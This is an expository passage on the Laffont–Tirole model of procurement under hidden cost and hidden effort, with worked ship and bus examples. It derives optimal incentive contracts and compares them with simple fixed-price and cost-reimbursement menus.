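# The Laffont–Tirole procurement model and its robust variants

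## The buyer, the supplier and the missing cost information

The Laffont–Tirole model is an economic theory of how a buyer should pay a supplier that knows more than the buyer about the cost of the job. The buyer is typically a government ordering a warship, contracting out a bus network or regulating an electricity company. The supplier knows how expensive the work is for a firm like itself, and its managers decide how hard to try to reduce that expense, but the buyer sees neither the underlying expense nor the effort. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, derived the contract with the best expected result for a buyer who knows the odds of each cost and how hard it is for the supplier to save money. In the robust variants, the buyer knows less than that and wants a contract that does tolerably well whatever the truth is.

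### A ship and two bad contracts

Suppose a navy needs one ship and only one yard can build it. If the yard made no effort to economise, the ship would cost β, the yard's innate cost, which is between $80 million and $100 million. The yard knows β, but the navy knows only the range and regards every figure in it as equally likely. The yard's managers can reduce the cost by an amount e, their effort, by haggling with subcontractors or reorganising the work, so the final cost is C = β − e.

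Saving money takes effort from the yard's managers, and part of that burden never appears in the ship's accounts. This private part, the disutility of effort, is ψ(e) = e²/40 in this example, where e is the amount saved and both are in millions of dollars. The first million saved adds almost nothing to the burden. Each further million adds more than the last, until at e = 20 saving one more dollar adds a full dollar of burden. Beyond that point, the added burden exceeds the saving. A yard that saves $20 million bears a burden of $10 million, so the right amount of effort is worth $10 million net, whatever the yard's innate cost.

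Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the navy pays whatever the ship turns out to cost. If a manager cuts the cost by $1 million, the navy keeps the whole saving and the manager gets nothing for the effort, so no manager cuts costs. The navy pays β, which averages $90 million, and the $10 million gain is lost.

Under a fixed-price contract, the navy pays a set sum and the yard keeps every dollar it saves, so the managers save the full 20. But the navy wants its ship for certain, so the price has to be high enough for even a yard with an innate cost of 100. Such a yard spends 80, bears a burden of 10, and will not sign for less than 90. A yard with an innate cost of 80 also signs, spends 60, bears the same burden of 10, and keeps 20 as profit. The navy pays $90 million every time, which is no better on average than before, so the yard collects the entire benefit of the effort.

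The two contracts tie exactly only because of the numbers in this example, but the two defects are general. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, that managers make no effort when the buyer covers every overrun, and that a fixed price all suppliers will accept leaves the efficient ones with very large payments. Buyers still use both forms. *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort* lists customised software in India, engines for the US Air Force and public transport in France as prominent examples.

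### The vocabulary of the problem

The navy knows neither the yard's β nor its effort. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, call the first kind of private information hidden knowledge (also known as adverse selection) and the second hidden action (also known as moral hazard). They add that private information does harm only when the two sides want different things. A yard that shared the navy's aims would report its cost and do its best.

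The navy can do better than either bad contract by offering a menu, a set of contracts from which the supplier picks one. Suppose it offers the yard either a fixed price of $80 million or reimbursement of its costs. A yard with an innate cost below $90 million takes the fixed price because it makes money that way, and any other yard chooses reimbursement. The navy then pays $80 million half the time and an average of $95 million the other half, for an overall average of $87.5 million. It also learns that a yard that turns down the fixed price has an innate cost of at least $90 million.

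A menu must satisfy two conditions. Incentive compatibility means that each supplier prefers the contract meant for it. A yard with β = 85 earns $5 million at the fixed price and nothing under reimbursement, while a yard with β = 95 would lose $5 million at the fixed price, so each chooses the contract the navy intends for it. Participation means that no supplier gets less than it needs to accept. A fixed price of $80 million with no alternative fails this condition, because a yard with β = 95 would refuse it and the navy would have no ship.

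The navy's probabilities for β are called its prior, or the cost distribution. F denotes the cumulative probabilities and f the density. Here the prior is uniform between 80 and 100. The best menu depends on the prior. If nearly all yards had innate costs close to 80, the navy would lower the fixed price and accept that it would occasionally reimburse a high-cost yard.

The navy could offer endlessly many menus, or use procedures with rounds of bids, audits and bonuses. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. Under any procedure, a yard with a given β, acting in its own interest, will end up with some final bill and some payment. The navy could instead ask the yard for its β and assign the bill and payment that a yard with the reported β would have reached. The yard gains nothing by lying, because a lie only gets it an outcome that it could have had under the old procedure and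 did not want. The menu above, for instance, is equivalent to asking for β and giving the fixed price to yards that report less than 90. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987) state in their survey, *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, that restricting attention to truthful direct mechanisms of this kind loses no generality.

The argument needs the navy to keep its word. If a yard said "85" and the navy then cut its price to 75, the least such a yard would accept, the next yard would not tell the truth. Caillaud and colleagues therefore assume that both parties are fully committed once they have signed. The buyer also makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Armstrong and Sappington (2005) admit in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* that economists make this assumption for technical convenience rather than for realism.

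### Where the model came from

Economists knew by the 1970s that regulated firms understood their own costs better than their regulators did, but they mostly studied particular rules of thumb, such as a cap on the firm's rate of return. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), Baron and Myerson were the first to look for the best of all possible policies, for a firm whose cost nobody could change. That same year, David Sappington let the firm reduce its cost through unobserved actions but considered only linear contracts. In 1986, Laffont and Tirole combined the two approaches by letting the firm reduce its cost through effort and placing no restriction on the form of the contract. Their 1993 book extended the analysis to quality, repeated dealings and the capture of regulators by the firms they oversee.

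Two models therefore have similar descriptions and are easy to confuse. In both, the supplier has one private number, the buyer has a prior over it, and low-cost suppliers are tempted to pass for high-cost ones. The models differ in what the buyer can observe and in what the contract can be based on.

### Cost observed, effort hidden

The ship example fits the Laffont–Tirole version. The buyer wants a fixed amount and sees the realised cost C = β − e, but not the shipyard's underlying cost β or its cost-reducing effort e. The buyer therefore can't tell whether a low cost is due to a low β, which is luck, or to hard work.

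Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, sets out a clean form of it. The supplier learns β, the buyer offers a contract, and the supplier accepts or refuses. If it accepts, it reports an innate cost, which may be false. The contract assigns to each report β′ a cost target C(β′) and a payment y(β′) on top of the cost itself, which the buyer covers. A supplier that misses its target pays a penalty, so it always hits the target. This removes effort as a separate problem. A supplier with innate cost β that reports β′ has to save exactly β − C(β′), no more and no less, and the only thing left for it to decide is what to report. Incentive compatibility is then the condition that, for every β and every false report β′,

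y(β) − ψ(β − C(β)) ≥ y(β′) − ψ(β − C(β′)),

and participation is the condition that the left-hand side is never negative.

Real ships also run over budget through bad luck, so it would be unreasonable to penalize the supplier for every missed target. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that random cost shocks do not change the results as long as both sides are indifferent to risk. The buyer can then reach the same outcome by sharing overruns with the supplier instead of imposing a penalty.

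If the buyer knew β, it would demand effort up to the point where the last dollar saved costs the supplier a dollar, ψ′(e) = 1, and pay the resulting cost plus ψ(e). For the ship, that means e = 20 and a total payment of β − 10, or $80 million on average. The navy can't achieve this by asking the yard for its β, because a low-cost yard would gain by overstating it. A yard with β = 80 that claims β = 100 receives a target of 80 and a total payment of 90. It meets the target with no effort and keeps 10, whereas it would have earned no profit by reporting truthfully. The profit that the buyer must therefore leave to low-cost suppliers is called their information rent, and the optimal contract trades it off against effort.

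### Cost never observed

In the Baron–Myerson version, the buyer never sees what the supplier spent. Baron and Myerson studied a regulated monopoly that reports its cost and receives a price and a subsidy that depend on the report. Recent work on procurement mostly uses an equivalent form in which the buyer purchases a quantity q for a total payment t. The supplier has a constant marginal cost θ, which only it knows and which it cannot reduce through effort. The contract can therefore specify only q and t.

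Suppose a city is buying bus service from an operator whose cost per kilometre, θ, is between $1 and $2. The city regards every value in that range as equally likely. It values q million kilometres of service at V(q) = 12√q million dollars, so each extra kilometre is worth less than the one before. If the city knew θ, it would buy kilometres until the last one was worth exactly what it cost, which gives q = 36/θ², and it would pay the operator only its cost. An operator with θ = 1 would run 36 million kilometres for $36 million, and an operator with θ = 2 would run 9 million for $18 million.

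This fails for the same reason as before. The operator with θ = 1 can claim to have θ = 2, collect $18 million for 9 million kilometres that cost it only 9, and pocket the rest. Incentive compatibility now requires, for every θ and every false report θ′,

t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ t(θ′) − θq(θ′),

with participation again requiring a left-hand side of at least zero. Armstrong and Sappington express the consequence for two possible costs: the low-cost firm's profit must be at least the high-cost firm's profit plus the cost difference times the quantity the high-cost firm supplies. For the buses that is 0 + 1 × 9, the same 9 as above. The formula also shows what the city can do about it, which is to buy less from operators that report high costs. The navy has no such option, since it needs one whole ship. It can only ask for less saving from yards that report high innate costs. Armstrong and Sappington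 regard this as the main difference between the two models: the buyer limits profits by distorting prices or quantities when cost is invisible, and by tolerating inefficiently high costs when it can see them.

So a result about one version does not automatically hold for the other. A rule for splitting overruns, for example, cannot be applied to the bus contract, because the city never learns whether there was an overrun. In both versions the supplier gains nothing by padding its accounts, because the navy sees the true cost perfectly and the city does not read the bus operator's books.

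This problem arises only if the buyer minds leaving profit with the supplier. A buyer that valued the supplier's dollar as highly as its own, and could raise money at no loss, could pay the yard $90 million and get efficient effort without being concerned about the profit. Laffont and Tirole rule this out by assuming that each dollar paid costs society 1 + Λ dollars, because taxes discourage useful activity. Armstrong and Sappington cite Laffont's estimate that Λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in poorer ones. Baron and Myerson instead give the firm's profit a smaller weight than consumers' gains, which leads to similar qualitative conclusions. Much of the robust literature uses neither assumption and counts only the buyer's own payoff, as the two examples here do.

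### What the buyer knows, and what it may not

The navy in the ship example does not know β or e, but it knows the cost distribution F and the exact disutility of effort, ψ(e) = e²/40. The optimal contract depends on both F and ψ. The city needs to know only the cost distribution and its own valuation of bus service, since its supplier makes no effort.

Garrett points out that a buyer with a history of cost-reimbursement contracts has a record of innate costs, because suppliers make no effort under such contracts and C equals β. The record doesn't show how suppliers would respond to an incentive, since they never had one. A government about to replace reimbursement with incentive contracts could therefore have a decent estimate of the distribution F and hardly any idea of ψ. But the record helps only if the next purchase resembles the earlier ones. *Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann,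 Heumann and Morris, 2025) lists cases where it does not: new products, a single policy that has to serve local, regional and federal agencies, and technologies or input markets that change quickly. In these cases F is in doubt as well.

The original model assumes that the buyer knows both the distribution of innate costs and the supplier's disutility of effort. The robust variants drop one assumption or the other, so the original optimum is a benchmark for what a buyer could achieve with both pieces of knowledge. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (Garrett, 2014) uses the Laffont–Tirole version of the model, but assumes that the buyer knows only the distribution of innate costs and not the disutility of effort.

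The other main contributions use the Baron–Myerson version and treat the distribution as uncertain. In *Robust Procurement* (2026), Mishra, Patil and Pavan study a buyer that worries θ could have any distribution over a known range, and may also worry that the good is worth less than its experts estimate. In *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026), Kambhampati ranks contracts by an ordered list of beliefs about cost, turning to the next belief only to break ties. Pavan's lecture slides, *Robust Contract Design*, present both papers alongside the work of Bergemann and colleagues in a common setting of quantities and payments. Bergemann and colleagues assume the least, since their buyer has no distribution at all. In their general result, the supplier's marginal cost need not be constant, and total cost can be any function of quantity that never falls or flattens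 out as output grows.

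## The optimal contract when cost is observed and effort is hidden

A buyer who knows the cost distribution F and the disutility of effort ψ can calculate the best contract exactly. The navy's best contract costs $86.67 million on average, compared with $90 million under either of the two bad contracts, $87.5 million under the menu that combined them, and $80 million if the navy could see the yard's innate cost. The derivation is shortest in Garrett's version of the Laffont and Tirole model, where the buyer wants only to minimise its expected total payment.

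### Why hidden effort drops out

Observing the final cost merges the navy's two problems, hidden cost and hidden effort, into one, because a yard with innate cost β that delivers at cost C must have saved exactly β − C. If y is the payment on top of the cost, the yard's profit after its private burden is

y − ψ(β − C).

Effort no longer appears in the expression, which contains two variables the navy can observe, y and C, and one it cannot, β. Laffont and Martimort call models like this "false moral hazard" because the supplier's action is hidden, but a buyer who knew β could work it out from the bill. In genuine moral hazard, as Caillaud and colleagues define it, noise prevents that inference, and the supplier has no private information before it acts.

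Caillaud and colleagues also point out that effort is a problem only when the buyer can observe cost. If the buyer can't, the supplier bears all its costs and so makes the efficient effort to reduce them. Observing cost lets the buyer reimburse it, which weakens the supplier's incentive to save. The buyer accepts this because reimbursement also limits the profit of a supplier that happens to have low costs.

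The buyer must still tell suppliers apart, and the shape of ψ makes that possible. Suppose two yards have each brought the bill down to $80 million, and ψ(e) = e²/40. A yard with β = 85 has saved $5 million, and saving another dollar would add 25 cents of burden. A yard with β = 95 has saved $15 million, and saving another dollar would add 75 cents. A bonus of 50 cents per dollar saved would therefore appeal only to the first yard. At any given final cost, a low-cost supplier finds further savings less burdensome than a high-cost supplier does. This property is called single crossing, and it holds whenever ψ is convex, meaning that each extra dollar of saving is more burdensome than the last.

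### How much profit honesty costs

The rent U(β) of a supplier with innate cost β is its profit after deducting its burden. This supplier can always claim that its innate cost is β + δ, where δ is tiny. It would then receive the costlier supplier's target and payment but reach the target with δ less effort, which reduces its burden by about ψ′(e)δ, where e is the effort the contract asks of the costlier supplier. To keep it honest, the buyer must make U(β) exceed U(β + δ) by at least that amount.

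The costlier supplier can also claim to be the cheaper one, and would need δ more effort to reach that target. This puts a ceiling on the gap between the two rents, because if the cheaper supplier's contract were much more generous, the costlier one would take it despite the additional effort. As δ shrinks, the floor and the ceiling meet, and

U′(β) = −ψ′(e(β)).

Economists call this an envelope argument. A small change in β might also change the supplier's best report, but because the supplier was already choosing its best report, that adjustment has no first-order effect on its profit. To first order, β changes profit only through its direct effect on the supplier's effort.

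The supplier with the highest possible innate cost, β₁, earns nothing. If it earned something, so would every other supplier, and the buyer could cut all payments by the same amount without changing anybody's report. Adding up the slope from β₁ downwards gives the information rent:

U(β) = ∫ ψ′(e(x)) dx, with x running from β up to β₁.

So a supplier's rent depends on the effort the contract requires from suppliers with *higher* costs, not on its own effort. The two bad contracts from the ship example are the extreme cases. Under cost reimbursement, nobody makes an effort, so ψ′ is zero and nobody earns a rent. Under a fixed price, every supplier cuts costs until ψ′ = 1, so the rent is β₁ − β, which is the $20 million that a yard with β = 80 kept.

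The argument so far rules out only small lies. Evans (2010), in *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility*, gives the condition that also rules out large ones: the cost target C(β) must not fall as innate cost rises. This means effort may rise by at most a dollar for each dollar increase in innate cost.

### Trading effort against rent

The buyer's total payment to a supplier is the final cost, plus the supplier's burden, plus its rent:

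C + y = β − e(β) + ψ(e(β)) + U(β).

The buyer would like e − ψ(e) to be large and U to be small. The rent formula makes these aims conflict, since it ties U to effort. To find the average rent, consider how often each ψ′(e(x)) is counted. It enters the rent of every supplier with an innate cost below x, and such suppliers make up a fraction F(x) of the total. The average rent is therefore the integral of F(x)ψ′(e(x)), which is the same as the average over suppliers of (F/f)ψ′(e). The average payment is then the average innate cost minus the average of

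e − ψ(e) − (F(β)/f(β)) ψ′(e).

Garrett calls this expression the virtual gain from effort. It consists of the true gain, e − ψ(e), less a charge for the rent that asking this supplier for effort creates elsewhere. Everything in it refers to a single β, so the buyer can choose the best effort for each innate cost separately. When the virtual gain has an interior peak, the best effort satisfies

1 − ψ′(e) = (F(β)/f(β)) ψ″(e).

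Suppose the navy asks yards with β close to 90 to save one more dollar. It gains 1 − ψ′(e) from each of them, and f measures how many there are. But the extra saving also raises ψ′ at that point by ψ″(e), and every yard with an innate cost below 90 collects that increase as extra rent. F measures how many of these lower-cost yards there are. The navy should stop asking for more saving when the gain, f × (1 − ψ′), equals the extra rent, F × ψ″.

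For the ship, F/f is β − 80 and ψ″ is 1/20, so the best effort is e = 100 − β. A yard with β = 80 saves the efficient $20 million, delivers at a cost of $60 million and earns a rent of $10 million. A yard with β = 90 saves $10 million, delivers at $80 million and earns $2.5 million. A yard with β = 100 saves nothing and earns no rent. The virtual gain averages $3.33 million, so the navy's bill falls from $90 million to $86.67 million.

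The supplier with the lowest possible cost makes the efficient effort in every version of this problem, because F is zero at that cost. No supplier is cheaper, so asking this one for more effort adds to nobody's rent. All others make too little effort, except that when the disutility has a kink, efficient effort can extend to a range of low-cost suppliers. The buyer chooses this shortfall to limit rents. For example, a navy that told yards with β = 90 to save 20 would gain $2.5 million from each of them, but it would have to pay more to every cheaper yard.

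Rasmusen (2003), in *notes on procurement*, gives a version with only two kinds of missile maker, normal firms and firms with special problems that add to cost. Suppose the government starts with one contract for both, set at the cost that a firm with special problems reaches when it makes the efficient effort. A normal firm reaches that cost with less effort, so the effort needed to save another dollar costs it less than a dollar. The government and the normal firm therefore both gain if the government adds a contract with a lower cost and a slightly higher fee. The government can gain further by asking less effort of firms with special problems and cutting their fee to match, which makes their contract less tempting to a normal firm. Rasmusen adds that the normal firm earns an above-market return without any corruption or political influence, because the government has to pay such firms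 to reveal that they have no special problems.

Effort falls steadily with innate cost if F/f rises with it, because the charge for rent then keeps growing. Garrett assumes this property, and a buyer who knows F can check it. It holds for the uniform distribution, where F/f is the distance from the lowest cost, but it can fail when suppliers come in clusters. If about half of all yards had innate costs near 80, about half had costs near 100 and very few lay between, f would be tiny at 90 and F/f would be enormous. The navy would ask for almost no effort from the rare yard in the middle, because more effort there would seldom benefit the navy but would raise the rent of about half of all yards. Near 100, f would be larger again, and so would the effort the formula gives. This is allowed as long as effort does not rise faster than innate cost. If it would rise faster under the formula, the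 buyer has to give a range of suppliers the same target, which Caillaud and colleagues call bunching.

### An example in which half the suppliers get no incentive

In the ship example, only the yard with the highest innate cost makes no effort. When savings are harder to achieve relative to the spread of costs, the buyer asks for no effort from a large share of suppliers. Suppose a project's innate cost is uniform between 1 and 2, in millions of dollars, and ψ(e) = e². The marginal burden is 2e, so efficient effort is 0.5, with a burden of 0.25 and a net gain of 0.25.

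If the buyer knew β, it would pay β − 0.25, or 1.25 on average. Under cost reimbursement it pays β, or 1.5 on average. A single fixed price that every supplier accepts must cover a supplier with β = 2, which spends 1.5 and bears a burden of 0.25, so the price is 1.75. Unlike the navy, this buyer does worse with the fixed price than with reimbursement, because the fixed price gains 0.25 but leaves an average rent of 0.5.

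For the best contract, F/f = β − 1 and ψ″ = 2. The condition becomes 1 − 2e = 2(β − 1), so

e(β) = 1.5 − β when β is below 1.5, and zero otherwise.

Above 1.5 the formula would give negative effort, so the buyer does best to reimburse the supplier's cost and pay nothing more. For any quadratic disutility ψ(e) = ke²/2, Garrett writes the solution as e = max(0, 1/k − F/f). Here k is 2; in the ship example it was 1/20.

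The rest follows by substitution. A supplier with β below 1.5 delivers at C = 2β − 1.5, which runs from 0.5 for the cheapest to 1.5. Its rent is the integral of 2(1.5 − x) from β to 1.5, which is (1.5 − β)². Its burden is also (1.5 − β)², so the payment above cost must be twice that amount. Written in terms of the final cost, which the buyer can see, this payment is

y(C) = (1.5 − C)²/2 for C between 0.5 and 1.5, and nothing for higher costs.

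A supplier with β = 1 cuts its cost by 0.5, to 0.5. The buyer reimburses that cost and adds a fee of 0.5, for a total payment of 1. The supplier's burden of effort is 0.25, so it keeps the other 0.25 of the fee as rent. A supplier with β = 1.25 cuts its cost by 0.25, to 1, and receives a fee of 0.125 on top of reimbursement. Half of that fee is rent. A supplier with β = 1.8 doesn't reduce its cost and receives only the 1.8 it spends.

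With these efforts, the virtual gain is (1.5 − β)² for suppliers below 1.5 and zero for the others. Its average over all suppliers is 1/24, or about 0.042, so the expected payment is 1.5 − 1/24, or about 1.458. The buyer saves less than 3% compared with plain reimbursement, and a sixth of what it would save if it knew β. Because the supplier has private information, no contract can do better unless the buyer learns more.

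The average rent is also 1/24, so the buyer and the supplier share the benefit of incentives equally. Garrett's analysis explains why. As β rises, the best attainable virtual gain falls at a rate equal to the slope of F/f times ψ′(e), again by the envelope argument. Adding this up over all suppliers shows that the buyer's average saving is the average of (F/f) × (slope of F/f) × ψ′(e), plus the virtual gain at the highest cost. The average rent is the average of the same product without the slope. For a uniform distribution the slope is 1, so the saving and the rent are equal whenever the highest-cost supplier makes no effort, as in both examples. With uniform costs, the buyer therefore gets at least half the benefit, whatever the disutility of effort, and more than half if the virtual gain at the highest cost is positive.

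### From a payment rule to a menu of contracts

Instead of asking the supplier for a report, the buyer could publish the rule y(C) and let the supplier choose a final cost. *A Complete Solution to a Class of Principal-Agent Problems* (Guesnerie and Laffont, 1984) proves that the two procedures can achieve the same outcomes. Any truthful reporting scheme produces a list of costs with matching payments, and if the buyer offers only the items on that list, each supplier's best choice is the same as before. Conversely, the revelation principle turns any published rule into a reporting scheme.

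Neither form is ready for use when bills also reflect luck. Caillaud and colleagues call a contract that penalises every missed target "knife-edged".

Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to replace the curve y(C) with its tangents. The curve slopes downwards, since its slope at any cost is −ψ′(e), where e is the effort of the supplier that chooses that cost. As Evans shows, it is also convex, meaning that it gets flatter as cost rises, as long as effort falls with innate cost. Each tangent is a simple contract: the supplier receives a set fee and bears a constant share s of any overrun, or keeps the same share of any saving. In the example, the tangents are

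y = s(1.5 − C) − s²/2, with s anywhere between 0 and 1.

The supplier picks s. At s = 1, it gets a fixed price of 1, whatever the project costs. At s = 0.5, the buyer pays 0.625 plus half the cost. At s = 0, the buyer just reimburses the cost. The two bad contracts are therefore at the ends of the optimal menu. The menu works because the fixed price is so low that only the supplier with the lowest costs chooses it, and the others choose contracts under which they bear a smaller share of the cost.

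Suppliers choose as the buyer intends because a convex curve lies on or above all its tangents. No contract on the menu pays more at any final cost than the original rule did, so no supplier can do better than before, but each can still get its old outcome by choosing the tangent at its old cost. For example, once the supplier with β = 1.25 has chosen a share s, it saves until its marginal burden 2e equals s. Its effort is therefore s/2 and its profit is 0.25s − s²/4. Profit is largest at s = 0.5, where the supplier saves 0.25 and earns 0.0625, as in the original scheme. At the fixed price of 1, it would save 0.5 and earn nothing.

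The menu of tangents works only if the curve is convex. If effort rose with innate cost over some range, the curve would bulge upwards there, and a tangent would pass above it at other costs. Evans describes how a high-cost supplier could then take the contract meant for a lower-cost one, present its higher bill as an overrun, and receive more than the original rule intended for it. The original rule would still work in this case. Evans quotes Laffont and Tirole's warning, from their 1993 book, against treating the linear menu as a general result.

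When the menu does work, it also works if the final cost is noisy. Suppose that cost is β − e + ε, where ε is an error that averages zero and that neither side can predict. Because each contract's payment is linear in cost, the average payment depends only on the average cost. A supplier that cares only about its average profit therefore chooses the same contract and effort as it would without noise, and the buyer pays the same on average. For the supplier with β = 1.25, suppose the recorded cost is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1 instead of 1. Its contract then pays 0.175 or 0.075 above cost, which averages the correct 0.125. The curved rule would pay 0.18 or 0.08, an average of 0.13. If every supplier received the extra 0.005, it would use up an eighth of what the buyer saves by using incentives.

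The buyer doesn't even have to know how large the errors are. Caillaud and colleagues stress that when the linear contracts reproduce the optimum at all, they do so for every distribution of the errors. This is a first, limited kind of robustness, and Laffont and Tirole's model has it without any loss of optimality.

### What public money costs

A buyer who minimises payments puts no value on the supplier's profit. The government in Laffont and Tirole's original model values that profit as much as taxpayers' money, but each dollar it spends costs society 1 + λ dollars, where λ is the shadow cost of public funds (Armstrong and Sappington write it as Λ). Rasmusen cites a US estimate of λ of about 0.3, which matches Laffont's figure for developed countries.

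Taxpayers lose (1 + λ)(C + y), and the supplier gains U. Because C + y equals β − e + ψ(e) + U, the net cost to society is

(1 + λ)(β − e + ψ(e)) + λU.

A wasted dollar therefore costs society 1 + λ, whereas a dollar of rent costs only λ, because someone gets to enjoy it. With this objective, the same steps as before lead to Laffont and Tirole's condition:

ψ′(e) = 1 − (λ/(1 + λ)) (F(β)/f(β)) ψ″(e).

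The only new element is the factor λ/(1 + λ), which scales down the charge for rent. At λ = 0 the charge disappears and every supplier makes the efficient effort. As λ grows without limit, the factor approaches 1 and the condition approaches that of the buyer who minimises payments. Such a buyer acts like a government that values public money so highly that the supplier's profit no longer matters in comparison.

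Rasmusen remarks that the model has similar properties with either objective. In both cases the cheapest supplier makes the efficient effort and the others make less, but the amounts differ greatly. At λ = 0.3 the factor is only 0.23, and effort in the example falls from 0.5 for the cheapest supplier to 0.27 for the costliest. No supplier is simply reimbursed for its cost, and even one with β = 2 keeps more than half of what it saves.

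| Contract in the example | Average gain from effort | Average rent | Average payment | Cost to society at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.250 | 0 | 1.250 | 1.625 |
| Best for a buyer who minimises payments | 0.083 | 0.042 | 1.458 | 1.854 |
| Best for a government with λ = 0.3 | 0.232 | 0.346 | 1.614 | 1.752 |
| Cost reimbursement | 0 | 0 | 1.500 | 1.950 |
| One fixed price that all accept | 0.250 | 0.500 | 1.750 | 1.775 |

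The ranking of the simple contracts depends on the buyer's objective. A buyer who minimises payments prefers reimbursement to the fixed price by a wide margin. For a government with λ = 0.3, the fixed price is much better than reimbursement and comes within about 1% of the best possible contract. This government accepts a higher average payment than under reimbursement because most of the extra money is a transfer to the supplier, and the added effort reduces real costs. A recommendation for or against fixed prices therefore depends partly on how much the buyer minds enriching its suppliers, which is as much a political judgement as an economic one.

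### What the formula needs

The solution relies on several assumptions besides those about what the buyer knows. One is that the supplier knows β before it signs. If a risk-neutral supplier learned β only after signing and could not then withdraw, its private information would cost the buyer nothing, as Laffont and Martimort show. In the example, the buyer could offer a fixed price of 1.25. The supplier would accept because it would break even on average, and it would then make the efficient effort. But a supplier with β = 2 would lose 0.5, and a real firm might choose bankruptcy over delivery.

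Another assumption is that every supplier has equally poor alternatives. Evans considers drug makers that can sell through Australia's public pharmaceutical scheme or on the private market, and defence firms that give up contracts in other countries. If low-cost firms have better alternatives, the buyer must compensate them for what they forgo, and a high-cost firm may then understate its cost to collect compensation for opportunities it does not have. This incentive works against the usual temptation to overstate cost and, if strong enough, reverses the pattern of rents. Evans finds that the menu of linear contracts survives when the value of a firm's alternative is a sufficiently convex function of its innate cost, and fails when the function is concave.

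The buyer must also commit not to renegotiate, even when both sides would gain from it. A supplier that chooses s = 0.2 in the example reveals that its innate cost is 1.4. It will save only 0.1, for a net gain of 0.09, when the efficient effort would yield 0.25. Both sides could profit by renegotiating and sharing the missing 0.16. But if suppliers expected that, a low-cost supplier would also choose s = 0.2 and wait for the better offer. The problem is worse when the buyer purchases repeatedly from the same supplier. For the version in which quantity varies, Laffont and Martimort show that if the supplier's cost stays the same, the best plan is to repeat the one-period contract. The buyer then continues to buy too little from a high-cost supplier even after the first period has revealed its cost.

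Both sides must be risk-neutral. Under a linear contract, the supplier bears a share s of every random overrun. A risk-averse supplier will want compensation for this, which gives the buyer a reason to lower s that is unrelated to rent. Evans notes, citing Laffont and Tirole, that linear contracts are then no longer optimal in general.

The formula also requires the density f. Two distributions can agree closely on the fraction of suppliers below any given cost but differ sharply in how tightly suppliers cluster around that cost. F/f would then differ, and so would the effort the buyer should demand. A record of past projects may be long enough to estimate F well but still leave f uncertain.

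Finally, the buyer needs to know the disutility function ψ at every level of effort that it might want to demand, including levels that no supplier has ever had a reason to try. The supplier's share of savings depends on the slope ψ′, and the sacrifice of effort depends on the curvature ψ″, which measures how much the share must rise to extract one more dollar of saving. The function must also be the same for all suppliers. Garrett gives an example where this is reasonable, in which the supplier's private information concerns the price of an input that it needs in a fixed quantity, however hard it works to save elsewhere.

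The optimal contract is sensitive to the choice of ψ. If ψ(e) were e²/2 instead of e² in the example, the optimal effort would be 2 − β. Every supplier except the one with the highest costs would then have an incentive to cut costs, whereas half have none when ψ(e) = e². Records from cost-reimbursement contracts fit both functions equally well.

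## How well two simple contracts do

Laffont and Tirole's optimal menu contains a separate contract for every share of the savings between none and all. Buyers rarely offer anything like it. Gottlieb and Moreira (2022) note in *Simple contracts with adverse selection and moral hazard* that the vast majority of construction contracts are variants of fixed price and cost reimbursement, with no menu. In *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, Rogerson (2003) considers a buyer who offers just a fixed-price contract and a cost-reimbursement contract and lets the supplier choose. If costs are uniformly distributed and the disutility of effort is quadratic, the buyer loses at most a quarter of what the optimal menu would save compared with plain reimbursement.

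### A fixed price or reimbursement

A supplier that accepts a fixed price P makes the efficient effort, which maximises e − ψ(e). Call the maximum k. The supplier's spending and burden then add up to β − k, and its profit is P − (β − k). Reimbursement would give it no profit, so it takes the fixed price if its innate cost is below P + k. Call this cutoff b. For each supplier below the cutoff, the buyer pays b − k instead of β, and so saves

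k − (b − β).

The buyer collects the full gain k from a supplier whose innate cost is at the cutoff b, and a dollar less for every dollar a supplier's innate cost is below b. If a supplier's innate cost is more than k below b, the buyer would have done better to reimburse that supplier's costs. The average saving adds up these amounts over all suppliers below b, and it depends on the disutility function only through k. Neither contract offers a partial incentive, so how a supplier would respond to one doesn't affect the buyer.

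To find the best cutoff, suppose the buyer raises the price by a dollar. It gains k from each supplier that now switches from reimbursement, and f(b) measures how many switch. It also pays a dollar more to every supplier already taking the fixed price, a fraction F(b) of the total. The buyer should stop raising the price when F(b)/f(b) = k.

In the example with innate costs between $1 million and $2 million and ψ(e) = e², k is 0.25 and F/f is β − 1. The cutoff is therefore $1.25 million and the fixed price is $1 million. A quarter of suppliers take the fixed price. Under reimbursement they would have cost the buyer $1.125 million on average, so the fixed price saves $125,000 on each of them, or about $31,000 per project averaged over all suppliers (1/32 of a million). The optimal menu saves about $42,000 (1/24 of a million), so the two contracts achieve exactly 75% of the optimal saving.

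The navy's choice between $80 million and reimbursement was also a menu of this kind, and $80 million was the best fixed price to offer. This menu saves $2.5 million, again 75% of the $3.33 million that the optimal menu would save. In both examples the best fixed price equals the lowest possible innate cost. This holds for any uniform distribution whose range is at least k, because the cutoff is then k above the lowest cost and the price is k below the cutoff. A buyer facing such a distribution can therefore set the best price without knowing k.

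For a uniform distribution of width Δ and a quadratic disutility, the two-contract menu saves k²/(2Δ) and the optimal menu saves 2k²/(3Δ), provided that Δ is at least 2k. The two-contract menu therefore achieves three quarters of the optimal saving for any k and Δ in this range. When Δ is less than 2k, its share is larger because one price suits most suppliers reasonably well. At Δ = k, the share is 86%.

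The two contracts miss a quarter of the optimal menu's gain because effort drops all at once instead of falling gradually. In the example, effort under the optimal menu falls steadily from 0.5 at β = 1 to zero at β = 1.5. Under the two contracts, it is 0.5 up to β = 1.25 and zero above that.

### Why the quadratic matters

The 75% depends on the shape of ψ, because k determines how much the two contracts save but not how much the optimal menu saves. Suppose each dollar saved imposes a burden of 50 cents and nobody can save more than half a million dollars. The efficient effort is still 0.5 and its burden is still 0.25, so k is unchanged. The fixed price of 1.00 still attracts the same suppliers and saves 1/32.

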